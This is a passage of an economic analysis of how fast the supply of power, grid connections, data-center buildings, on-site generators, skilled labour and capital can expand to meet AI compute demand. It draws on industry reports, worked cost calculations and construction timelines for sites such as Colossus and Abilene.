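Supply has responded to the boom, but slowly. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 gigawatts under contract in September 2025, and the total reached 116 gigawatts nine months later, an increase of 87%. The company plans to raise output by 50% between 2026 and 2030, or about 11% a year, but an analyst at BNP Paribas told Utility Dive that the last step, to 30 gigawatts, depends on further orders. Mitsubishi's chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, warned that doubling capacity does not mean the company wants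 to book twice as many orders immediately. Turbine makers have reason to be careful, since GE cut 12,000 jobs in its power business in 2017 after demand fell.

Siemens Energy's forecasts suggest that a shortage could last. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, thinks the market could reach 120 gigawatts a year, half of it in the United States. The company plans more than 30 gigawatts of combined-cycle turbine capacity by 2030, according to *Siemens Energy rises after €6bn buyback plan*. That figure may include steam turbines, so it is not directly comparable with GE Vernova's 30 gigawatts. Even if both companies reached 30 gigawatts of gas turbines, they would supply only half of a 120-gigawatt market. Smaller makers can fill some of the gap. Sonal Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market.

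AI firms can increase their supply of turbines faster than the industry can increase production, because they can get turbines that would otherwise go to other buyers. Memory has similarly shifted from phones to accelerators. Data center operators and customers in the Middle East placed about half of Siemens Energy's turbine orders in its third fiscal quarter, according to Euronext. Bruch said that many other buyers had postponed their decisions as capacity went to data centers and the United States.

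Demand for gas turbines may have cooled a little in the autumn. GE Vernova's total orders rose 96% to $29.3 billion in the third quarter, according to FinanzNachrichten's *GE Vernova* (2026), but the headline of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* suggests turbines contributed less to that growth.

### Restarted and new reactors

Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of the construction. The owner inspects the plant, repairs or replaces worn equipment, trains operators and gets the regulator's permission to load fuel. When Constellation agreed in September 2024 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the power to Microsoft, it aimed for 2028 and later moved the date to 2027. At Palisades in Michigan, the owner began applying to the regulator in 2023 and received permission to return to operating status in August 2025, but still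 had repairs to finish.

Restarting a closed nuclear reactor takes three to four years, which is quick for nuclear power, but few American reactors can be restarted. Palisades, the Three Mile Island reactor and Duane Arnold in Iowa have a combined capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts, enough for two large AI sites. Most other closed American reactors are too far into dismantling, so restarts cannot add much more capacity even if electricity prices rise sharply.

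New reactors take far longer. The owner of Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the two most recent in the United States, applied for a license in 2008 and received it in 2012. Workers poured the first concrete for the reactors in 2013, and the units began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. A new design, unfinished engineering drawings, the main contractor's bankruptcy and a lack of experienced workers contributed to the delay.

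A second plant of the same design should take less time to build. China, which builds reactors continuously, usually needs five to seven years of construction, and the first reactor at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates took just under nine. Even at China's pace, a reactor that a company decides on in 2027 would deliver no power before the early 2030s, and a US reactor would need a license before construction. Small modular reactors, built from factory-made parts, might be quicker, but they have almost no commercial record. Crosier and colleagues had to assume a rate for Texas and chose one 250-megawatt unit every four years.

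### Connecting to the grid

Before a power plant or data center can connect to the grid, the grid operator must study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra power. If they cannot, they must be upgraded first. Each applicant changes the results for those behind it in the queue, so when one withdraws, the operator may have to repeat its studies.

According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* reports, a typical US power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to commercial operation, up from three years in 2015 and less than two in 2008. At the end of 2024, about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed capacity was waiting in connection queues, almost twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. Most of it will probably never be built, since by the end of 2023 developers had completed only 14% of the capacity that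 entered the queues between 2000 and 2018.

These medians describe power plants and batteries, so they matter to AI firms that want new generation on the public grid. Data centers, like other large electricity consumers, connect through a different process, often run by the local utility. Song and colleagues collected separate figures for data centers, measured from planning to connection.

| Region | Operating capacity (MW) | Planned capacity (MW) | Years to connection |
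|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 850 | 250 | 10 |
| Tokyo | 1,200 | 1,705 | 10 |
| Frankfurt | 800 | 1,228 | 7 |
| London | 1,290 | 1,300 | 7 |
| Virginia | 11,300 | 37,500 | 7 |
| Atlanta | 1,800 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Singapore | 1,000 | 237 | 4 |
| Sydney | 750 | 1,102 | 3 |
| Dallas | 1,800 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 750 | 998 | 2 |

How long developers wait depends more on the spare capacity of the local grid than on how much they plan to build. Developers in Dallas plan more than five times the capacity they operate, yet they wait a quarter as long as developers in Amsterdam, who plan less than a third of theirs. Amsterdam's grid has so little spare capacity that the city has stopped accepting new data centers, and the long wait there probably also explains why so few companies plan to build. A company that can build anywhere therefore faces a much shorter delay than one that must build in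 Amsterdam or Tokyo, although waits in Dallas could grow if enough companies choose it.

Part of the wait comes from "first come, first served" rules, which encourage developers to apply early and in several places, even for projects that may never go ahead. Duplicate orders inflate chip backlogs in the same way, though a place in the grid queue often costs less than a chip order. Grid operators in Texas, Britain, France and the mid-Atlantic region of the US now favor projects that are ready to build. Japan can penalize customers above 30 megawatts that take too long to settle their final capacity, and since January 2026 the Netherlands has given priority to housing, hospitals, schools and defense.

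Better rules can remove speculative projects from a queue, but they do not add capacity to a full grid. When Song and colleagues wrote, the grid operators in Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands had paused new applications. Ireland has ended its pause but now requires data centers of roughly 10 megawatts or more to provide generation on site or nearby.

### Transformers and high-voltage lines

Large transformers weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers design most of them for a particular site. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand around a core of special steel, dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the finished unit at high voltage. Some of these stages take months, but the wait for a place in the factory is usually longer.

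In *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), the International Energy Agency found that buyers waited up to four years for large transformers and two to three years for cables, almost twice as long as in 2021. Cables for long direct-current lines could take more than five years. In the US, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, reported in 2024 that large transformers had lead times of 80 to 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years.

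Manufacturers are expanding slowly. Siemens Energy plans to increase its capacity for transformers and high-voltage switchgear by about 50% by 2030, according to Utility Dive. The division that makes them had a backlog of €51 billion in June 2026. Part of the expansion is at existing sites, including a €220 million investment in a transformer factory in Nuremberg, Siemens Energy reported. Winding and testing transformers also requires skilled workers, who take more than a few months to train.

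A transformer delays a data center only if it arrives after everything else. A developer who orders a transformer with a four-year lead time at the start of a seven-year connection process will have it in time. In Dallas, where the process takes two and a half years, the same transformer would delay the project. Song and colleagues note that some completed data centers still lack a grid connection because equipment is late.

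Transmission lines take longer than transformers because they cross other people's land. The planner has to show that the line is needed, choose a route, study its environmental effects, get permits from every authority along the route, buy the right to use the land and settle who pays. Construction then takes perhaps two to three years. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts the total at four to eight years in advanced economies.

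American lines can take much longer. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to the federal Bureau of Land Management in 2008. The bureau approved a route in 2015, but the developers later had to change part of it, partly because the military objected. They received final approval in May 2023 and began construction that September. Because 15 years had passed before construction began, doubling the number of construction crews would have shortened the project very little.

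In 2024, the US Department of Energy adopted a rule that sets a standard two-year schedule for the federal permitting of large interstate lines. The rule could shorten that stage considerably, though states and landowners can still delay a project. Replacing the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more current is much faster than building a new line because utilities don't have to find a route.

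### Using the grid outside peak hours

Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so plants and lines have spare capacity at most other times. According to Song and colleagues, operators generally test a new connection against the annual peak and assume the customer will never cut its demand. They may therefore turn away a data center that the grid could serve for all but a few dozen hours a year.

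Suppose a grid has a peak of 100 gigawatts, and demand exceeds 95 gigawatts for 40 hours a year, by an average of 2 gigawatts. A 5-gigawatt group of data centers could run at full power the rest of the time without raising the peak. In those 40 hours, it would have to cut its use by a total of 80 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.2% of the 43,800 gigawatt-hours it could use in a year.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University made this calculation for most of the United States in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional grids that cover about 95% of the country's peak demand, and added a constant new load to each. Whenever the total exceeded the grid's existing seasonal peak, they reduced the new load enough to bring the total back to that peak. They then found the largest load that would lose no more than a chosen share of its yearly consumption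 to these reductions.

| Share of yearly consumption lost | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The reductions are mostly partial. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing equals 22 hours at full power, so spreading the loss over 85 hours means running about a quarter below full power on average. If a gigawatt of data centers costs $50 billion and lasts five years, leaving 0.25% of it idle wastes about $25 million a year. Most AI developers would pay that to connect a few years earlier. They could also use their own batteries or generators to keep computing during the peak.

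However, 76 gigawatts is an upper estimate. The study treats each region as if power could flow freely within it, but a data center connects at one place, where a single line or substation may already be full. It also assumes that the capacity that met the highest peak is available all year, but owners shut power plants for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. And 76 gigawatts running almost constantly would use about 670 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times what American data centers used in 2025. Existing plants would have to burn much more fuel, which would raise prices even without new construction.

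The operator also has to be sure that the data centers will cut their demand on the hottest afternoon of the year. A cloud company that has promised its customers uninterrupted service may not want to guarantee that, though training runs can pause more easily than services for users. Electric cars or new factories could also use up the spare capacity before AI firms do.

Even a third of the estimate would be about 25 gigawatts, more than the roughly 20 that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects the US to add in 2026. Utilities can provide this capacity using contracts and control equipment, much faster than they can build a new line. Six of the nine operators that Song and colleagues compared already offer connections that let them limit a customer's supply. In January 2026, PJM announced a program that lets large consumers connect before it finishes the upgrades they need.

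### Why high prices may not bring new plants quickly

In September 2026, Crosier and colleagues published a model in which an investor builds less as it accumulates plants. The model is based on Texas, with 55 gigawatts of ordinary demand growing 3% a year, 8 gigawatts of data centers and an average wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. About 26 new data centers arrive at random times each year and together add an average of 6 gigawatts. The price then settles where demand equals supply.

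The investor cannot choose when a plant will be ready, but more effort makes an early completion likelier. The cost rises faster than the effort. In the simplest version:

effort = value of one more plant − minimum cost of starting

If the result is negative, the investor does nothing. The value of one more plant includes that plant's future revenue, minus what the investor loses on its other plants because the new one lowers the price.

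That loss can exceed the revenue from a new plant. At the starting price, an extra 100 megawatts would earn about $3,000 an hour. According to the model's demand curves, it would also lower the price by about 7 cents per megawatt-hour, costing the owner of the other 63 gigawatts about $4,200 an hour. Adding a plant raises that owner's current revenue only when the price is above about $36 per megawatt-hour. A newcomer with no other plants would keep almost all of the $3,000.

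With no new supply, the price in the model doubles to about $60 in ten years. If developers build at the historical pace of about 5.8 gigawatts a year, the price averages $33 after six years, with a standard deviation of about $6. If the investor chooses the pace, the price reaches $46 to $49. When the investor can also choose between technologies, it stops building coal plants and large reactors first as supply catches up, and keeps building gas, solar, wind and small reactors for longer.

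The last price is surprisingly high. With average demand growth, it implies that the investor adds only about 3 to 10 gigawatts in six years, while the historical pace would add about 35. The investor owns every plant and counts only six years of revenue, although a gas plant can run for 30. A plant that opens in the fifth year therefore has one year to repay its cost. The model also uses illustrative costs instead of measured ones. It shows how an investor could have an incentive to hold back construction, but its prices are a poor forecast for Texas.

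Two other assumptions work in the opposite direction. The model assumes that buyers cut consumption by about 7% when the price rises 10% from its starting level, roughly twice the long-run response that past studies have found. If real buyers respond less, each new plant lowers the price further and the owner has even more reason to wait. The model also has no minimum construction time, so a plant could open the day after the investor decides to build it. Its slow response comes entirely from the investor's incentives, but a real investor would also have to wait for a turbine and a grid connection.

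Newcomers lack this incentive to hold back, but a newcomer that responded to high prices in mid-2026 would still have waited three to five years for a large turbine. It would also have had to estimate the price of electricity in the 2030s, after everyone ahead of it in the queue had opened a plant.

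## Data-center buildings and on-site power

A developer that cannot wait for a large turbine or a grid upgrade can generate power at the data center with smaller machines. These cost more per kilowatt, and many need more gas for the same electricity. But developers can often have them running within two years, about as long as a large data center takes to build, so power need not delay the project. It is less clear whether this still works at tens of gigawatts, when small generators and electricians may both be in short supply.

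### How builders put up a data center

*The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) divides a data center into site, shell and systems. Crews first clear and level the site and pour foundations, work that can't be moved to a factory. They then build the shell, which consists of the structure, walls and roof. Next they install the systems, which supply power and cooling, and finally the server racks.

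Simpler building shells save a lot of time. A two-story concrete data center in Virginia took 18 to 20 months to deliver. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer QTS used a steel frame, which it finished about five months after breaking ground, and delivered the building after about 11 months. In Ohio, Meta put up fabric-covered halls, and eight were standing nine months after it announced them. These halls still need power, cooling and testing, so they were not yet a working data center at that point.

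Installing and testing a data center's systems takes about as long as putting up the building's shell when construction is fast. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if power or cooling equipment is late.

Prefabrication shortens this stage because a factory can assemble electrical rooms while crews work on the foundations. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that factory-built power rooms cut the time until a hall is ready for servers from 16.7 months to about 13. Using factory-built parts throughout would save 7 to 9 months, or about 36%, and lower the cost per megawatt by about 8%. These savings are modeled and imply a build time of 19 to 25 months without prefabrication, so a developer that already builds in 11 months would save less.

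Some advertised time savings cover only one step of construction. Liang's *Amazon cuts AI data center build time from 15 weeks to 3* reports on Amazon's Project Houdini, but a whole data center takes far longer than 15 weeks to build. According to Bontigui and colleagues, the project prefabricates the hall that houses the servers, which saves Amazon about 12 weeks on that step.

### Construction times at five sites

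Epoch AI dates the progress of large sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It has separate pages for *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, and for *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* in Indiana, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* in Texas and *Meta Hyperion* in Louisiana. The megawatt figures below cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other needs add 20% to 50%.

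| Site | First visible work | First large cluster | Months | Latest capacity | Months since first work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 139 MW, September 2024 | 4 | 340 MW, first reached July 2025 | 15 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW, October 2025 | 8 | 1,246 MW, November 2026 | 21 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 398 MW, June 2025 | 16 | 1,037 MW, October 2026 | 32 |
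| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW, September 2025 | 16 | 824 MW, November 2026 | 29 |
| Hyperion | December 2024 | 1,632 MW, expected January 2028 | 36 | none yet | |

The newest figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's ranking of the largest sites. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so small differences between sites mean little.

xAI says it built the first Colossus system in 122 days. Epoch's dates give 131 days from the first visible work to 100,000 H100s, which is close. But xAI put the machines in a vacant Electrolux factory, so the figure leaves out most of the site and shell work. xAI also says it doubled the system in another 92 days, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports, while Epoch's dates suggest nearly six months.

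Colossus 2 is a better guide to how fast a data center can be built, although it also included an existing building. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts and could reach a gigawatt three months later. But it had 490 megawatts of computing equipment in April 2026, over a year after work began, and 946 megawatts in June.

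Patel says that Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months. That figure must either refer to single buildings or exclude site work, because the first seven buildings at New Carlisle took 16 months from land clearing. If the systems took the usual five months, about three would remain for the foundations and shell. This is possible for a simple building, since Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, made each of its shells weathertight in under eight weeks.

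Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts of total power at Abilene in about two years and took nearly two and a half. A year after the walls started going up, and 16 months after land clearing, it announced that the first phase was live. The later buildings were delayed, and in April 2026 Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the last two from July to November. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch estimates that the other two began operating around November 1.

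Meta's Hyperion has the longest construction time because Epoch measures it up to the first phase, which is larger than any of the other sites is today. Building 1,632 megawatts in 36 months would average 45 megawatts a month, compared with 28 at Abilene, 32 at New Carlisle and 59 at Colossus 2, but those three sites could start using part of their capacity much earlier. Epoch's forecast for Hyperion is now about two years earlier than its previous one of late 2029 or 2030. Epoch's September 2026 timeline has substations for a 1.8-gigawatt load in service by December 2026, a year before the data center starts, so the grid connection does not seem to be what Meta is waiting for.

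A new campus takes about a year and a half to go from bare ground to its first large cluster, and two to three years to reach a gigawatt. This is shorter than a fab's lead time, and a campus is useful long before its last building is finished.

### Smaller generators

Developers who generate their own power mostly use gas. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers, found that about 75% of the on-site equipment it could identify burns gas, as reported by the International District Energy Association (2026). Hardly any developers planned to build renewables in the short term. Buyers could get small machines within months.

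Installation takes longer than delivery. The energy research firm Enverus estimates that engines, small and medium turbines, and fuel cells take 18 to 24 months to reach commercial operation, and that a large combined-cycle plant takes up to 80 months.

| Source | Time to power | Forecast additions, 2026–30 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | 13 months at Abilene | no separate figure | high fuel use |
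| Other small and medium turbines | 18–24 months | 6.2 GW | high fuel use |
| Reciprocating and ship engines | 18–24 months | 7.1 GW | air permits |
| Fuel cells | 18–24 months | 4.8 GW | high purchase price |
| Solar with batteries | about 24 months | 2 GW at most | land and cloudy weeks |

Manufacturers rarely publish prices for individual machines. According to Patel's interview, a large combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and the alternatives cost up to $3,500.

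An aeroderivative turbine is an aircraft engine adapted to drive a generator. Crusoe ordered 10 from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, and it finished a 360-megawatt plant at Abilene in January 2026, according to Cleanview. GE Vernova's chief executive called such machines less efficient "bridges" (S&P Global, 2025). He expected them to run almost constantly for about five years, then become backup as large turbines arrive. A buyer would therefore pay for the extra fuel for only part of the plant's life.

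Reciprocating engines use pistons, like a truck engine. The developer Vantage ordered more than 670 of them for another OpenAI site, in Shackelford County, Texas. Together they can generate 2.58 gigawatts, or about 4 megawatts each. Epoch AI estimates that the site will need about 2 gigawatts, so Vantage is buying nearly 30% extra capacity, probably to cover for engines that fail or need maintenance.

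Delays in air permits can cancel out the time saved by on-site power. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius and its partner secured 400 megawatts of ship engines for a Microsoft data center, but opponents repeatedly blocked the permit. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* notes that if the plant does not qualify for a "minor" pollution permit, a "major" one would take years. Texas, by contrast, approved Crusoe's 360-megawatt plant in six days. xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval.

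Fuel cells pollute less because they turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2026 that both the New Jersey site and Project Jupiter, an Oracle site for OpenAI in New Mexico, had switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells because of permit delays. But fuel cells still need gas, and New Mexico's land office had blocked Project Jupiter's pipeline in March.

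On-site power has not always been faster or more reliable. According to Cleanview, Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of power and cooling problems. Cleanview also notes that New Carlisle, which uses grid power, became the first gigawatt data center in March 2026. That comparison favors the grid because Amazon started New Carlisle a year before xAI started Colossus 2, which reached nearly the same size in only about 16 months. Abilene's delay does not show that on-site power is slow, because its power plant looked complete in March 2026, when several buildings were still unfinished.

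### Why developers accept expensive power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Patel estimates an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, including the data center. He says paying $3,500 per kilowatt for a power plant instead of $1,500 would add only a few cents an hour, and doubling the price of power would raise the total to about $1.50.

The electricity needs of an H100 make it possible to check this. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, design for a peak of 131 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.31 kilowatts each. The more expensive plant therefore adds:

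$2,000 × 1.31 = $2,620 per H100

$2,620 ÷ 43,800 hours = about 6 cents an hour

With 10% interest it is about 8 cents, and it would be less if the owner spread the cost over the plant's whole life, since a generator should outlast the chips. An H100 uses about one kilowatt on average, including its share of cooling, so Patel's figures of an extra 10 cents an hour and 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour are consistent with each other.

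These estimates may still be too optimistic. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that small aeroderivative plants in eastern Colorado produce power at 25 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with less than 6 cents for grid power in the cheapest states. That difference would add at least 19 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's chief executive has said its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. An ordinary building with power equipment costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. If the gas plants accounted for the whole difference, they would add 25 to 31 cents an hour before interest. An H100 would then cost about $1.70 an hour, well below the $2.40 that some AI developers have agreed to pay to rent one.

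Buyers will pay much more for an input they need if it is a small part of their total cost. Marshall made the same point about plasterers, whose wages could rise sharply without adding much to the cost of a house. Paying more increases supply, however, only if a substitute exists. Data centers need electricity, but engines and fuel cells can generate it in place of large turbines, and they are worth buying because their price hardly matters to an AI developer.

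Suppose AI firms can get 5 gigawatts a year of large turbines at $1,500 per kilowatt, and within two years can get another 5 gigawatts a year of small machines at $3,500. A 133% price increase then doubles the supply, so the elasticity is 0.75. If firms could use only large turbines, and the same price increase led makers to raise output by 20% in that time, the elasticity would be 0.15. EUV machines have no comparable substitute, so paying more for them adds little supply.

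Some substitutes already exist in other industries. Oilfield companies use small turbines and engines to power drilling, and S&P Global reports that they are moving this equipment to data centers at higher prices and on longer contracts. The number of machines these companies own limits how much they can move.

### What a faster start is worth

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on waiting. For 4,317 locations across the continental US, they designed the cheapest power supply for 100,000 H100s that would keep the data center running 99% of the time. They compared solar panels with batteries, an on-site gas plant with diesel backup, and a grid connection. Then they added the value of the computing lost before each one was ready:

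adjusted cost per kWh = (building and running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The calculation discounts both costs and electricity at 7% a year. It values an idle H100 at the rental price of $2.40 an hour, so each year of waiting costs:

100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 = $2.1 billion

If on-site power costs 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the same data center's power bill rises by about $175 million a year. Saving one year would therefore pay for about 12 years of the more expensive power.

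The study assumes that solar with batteries takes two years to build and that a grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the state. It assumes that a gas plant takes four years, because turbines take three years to arrive and about 30% of the construction cannot be done until then. In a second scenario, the gas plant takes three years.

| Time to build the gas plant | Solar cheapest | Gas cheapest | Grid cheapest |
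|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 85% of locations | almost none | 15% |
| Three years | 56% | 35% | 9% |

Solar is the best on-site option despite its high price. In West Texas it costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour if the whole site runs on direct current, which avoids some equipment and conversion losses, and 33 cents with ordinary alternating current. The cost depends more on the worst run of cloudy days than on total sunshine, because the batteries must last through it. Solar power costs 21 cents at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, though both get about the same yearly sunlight.

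The 85% figure probably overstates the case for solar. A developer that knows its power will be late can also buy its chips later, so a delay costs it the profit on the computing rather than the full rent. At Patel's cost of $1.40 an hour, the profit on a $2.40 rental is $1.00. In the median location, solar and the grid cost the same when an hour of computing is worth $1.61, so at $1.00 the grid would be cheaper in more than half the locations. But a leading AI developer may value an early start at more than the market rent, and a developer that already has idle chips loses the full rent.

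The choice of alternatives to solar matters even more. The study leaves out engines and fuel cells, and it gives small turbines the same three-year delivery time as large ones, although Crusoe had a plant running 13 months after its first order. If gas power takes 18 to 24 months, solar is no faster, and gas is cheaper per kilowatt-hour at large sites in most of the country. This is consistent with what developers are buying. Solar also needs hundreds to thousands of acres, and suppliers do not yet make all the direct-current equipment in the study at scale. The study's central finding is that a year's delay costs more than expensive electricity, and this does not depend on solar being the best choice.

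### Limits on small generators

Patel expects each of the main on-site sources to supply tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade, and all of them together to supply hundreds. He counts 16 makers of gas-powered generators with hundreds of gigawatts of data-center orders. Enverus expects far less on-site capacity, 31.6 gigawatts in the US from 2026 to 2030. It expects no more than 7.1 gigawatts from engines, the largest of the three small sources it lists.

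Part of the gap comes from different views of demand. Enverus says on-site power will serve 22.5 gigawatts of data centers, about 36% of all US additions, which implies total additions of about 62 gigawatts over five years. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of additions in 2026 alone. If the US added 20 gigawatts every year and the on-site share stayed at 36%, on-site power would serve 36 gigawatts instead of 22.5. That is still far below Patel's hundreds of gigawatts, although that order count may include other countries.

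Orders are also a poor guide to what developers will build. SemiAnalysis reports that buyers have begun reselling turbines from failed projects. Resale makes existing machines available sooner, but suggests that the backlog overstates real demand.

The fuel-cell maker Bloom announced in 2025 that it would double its factory capacity to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. At that rate it would make 8 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, enough for Enverus's forecast but not for tens of gigawatts. To supply 20 gigawatts in those four years, it would have to average 5 gigawatts a year. Patel argues that Bloom can add production quickly because new capacity soon pays for itself.

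Delivery times for small generating equipment are already growing. Cleanview found that waits for aeroderivative turbines lengthened quickly as developers such as Crusoe rushed to buy them, which is partly why others turned to truck-mounted generators and ship engines. These alternatives add supply, but they usually cost more or create new permit problems. The supply of on-site power is therefore quite elastic over two years at a scale of a few gigawatts, but probably less elastic at tens of gigawatts a year.

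### Electricians and other skilled workers

Both buildings and on-site power plants need electricians, so a developer cannot avoid a labor shortage by leaving the grid. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electricians do 30% to 40% of the work on a data center and that the US will start to run short of them in 2027, with the worst shortages in states such as Texas and Ohio. Crusoe raised wages by 30% to attract workers to the Abilene site, where more than 9,000 people worked at the peak.

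At Abilene's ratio, each gigawatt under construction needs about 7,500 workers, including perhaps 2,250 to 3,000 electricians. Dwarkesh Patel says in the interview that the US has roughly 800,000 electricians. Twenty gigawatts would need 45,000 to 60,000 of them, or 6% to 8%, and a hundred gigawatts would need 28% to 38%. These estimates assume peak staffing, which overstates the need, but a country that adds 20 gigawatts a year has more than 20 under construction at once, because a large campus takes over two years to build.

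Higher wages mostly draw electricians from other work, because training new ones through a US apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, about as long as building a new fab. Dylan Patel calls labor a huge constraint but expects developers to get around much of it by importing large prefabricated sections from Asia, such as whole rows of servers with wiring and cooling already installed. Bontigui and colleagues predict that more than 30% of operating capacity will use modular construction by the end of 2028. Their forecast of a labor shortage assumes that each gigawatt will keep needing the same amount of labor, so prefabrication could delay the shortage or make it milder.

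## Capital and the decision to commit it

Companies can raise money for AI faster than they can build the infrastructure it pays for. The largest can raise tens of billions of dollars within days or weeks, while even a quickly built data center takes most of a year. Investors can also pull back within weeks, but an AI company has to sign multi-year contracts before it knows how much revenue it will have.

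### How fast companies raise money

| Seller | Amount | Start | Completion | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private investment | $40 billion | announcement, March 31, 2025 | last installment, late December 2025 | 9 months |
| Meta, bonds | $30 billion | October 30, 2025 | same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic, shares | $81.3 billion | public filing, October 26, 2026 | price set November 18, 2026 | 23 days |
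| Four companies, several sales | $50 billion and €15 billion | October 29, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 1 week |

Anthropic's start date comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its pricing date from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Its IPO was the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold some of the shares, so Anthropic did not receive all the money. Moltzen's *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (2026) reports the four companies' total. For the share and bond sales, completion means the date the seller set the price, and investors normally pay a few days later.

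These times leave out preparation, just as TSMC's announcement dates leave out the planning of a fab. A company going public usually needs months to prepare its accounts and prospectus. Meta could sell bonds in a day because investors already knew its finances. OpenAI's round took longest to complete because SoftBank, the main investor, paid in installments, and part of the money depended on OpenAI reorganizing.

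A company that can't show it is able to pay can wait months for computing power. Patel says that for about four months, cloud companies refused to sign contracts with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds once it had raised the money, and by early 2026 it had announced another $110 billion. Renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so $110 billion would rent 8 to 11 gigawatts for one year, several times what OpenAI had, but only about two gigawatts for five years, the length of most of its contracts. This is one reason AI companies raise far more than they need for the current year.

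Borrowing can also shrink quickly. Worldwide AI debt sales fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). A few weeks later, the four companies Moltzen discusses raised more than twice September's total in one week.

### From spending to computing power

Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft together planned about $600 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Patel puts the total for the whole supply chain at about $1 trillion. Much of this money adds no computing power in 2026. According to Patel, a big part of Google's planned $180 billion pays for data centers that will be ready in 2027, and another part pays for deposits on turbines due in 2028 and 2029. Likewise, companies paid in 2025 for part of the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the US to add in 2026.

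Suppose a gigawatt costs $50 billion. The owner pays $35 billion of it for chips in the year the site opens, $10 billion for buildings a year earlier, and $5 billion for power equipment two years earlier. If companies add 20 gigawatts in 2026, 30 in 2027 and 45 in 2028, they spend in 2026:

chips for 2026: 20 × $35 billion = $700 billion

buildings for 2027: 30 × $10 billion = $300 billion

power for 2028: 45 × $5 billion = $225 billion

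Of the $1,225 billion total, 43% is for later years. Dividing the total by $50 billion per gigawatt would give 24.5 gigawatts in 2026 instead of 20. The faster companies grow, the larger this error becomes.

In this example, a company can reserve its power for 2028 by paying a tenth of the eventual cost. Chips are the largest payment and come last, so a company that runs short of money halfway could own finished buildings with no chips to put in them.

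A company can buy computing power sooner if another customer gives it up. Patel estimated that Anthropic had roughly 2 to 2.5 gigawatts in early 2026, and he expected it to reach 5 or 6 by the end of the year, far above its original plans. It could do this partly by renting chips as other customers' contracts expired. But few contracts expire at any one time. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, more than 98% of the computing power is on contracts of over three years.

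Buyers who commit late pay more for computing power. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on an amended version of the company's filing. That was about half of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* says Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure that quarter. The supply of computing power to a single rich buyer can thus be quite elastic within a year, even if the world's total supply barely responds.

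### When lenders hesitate

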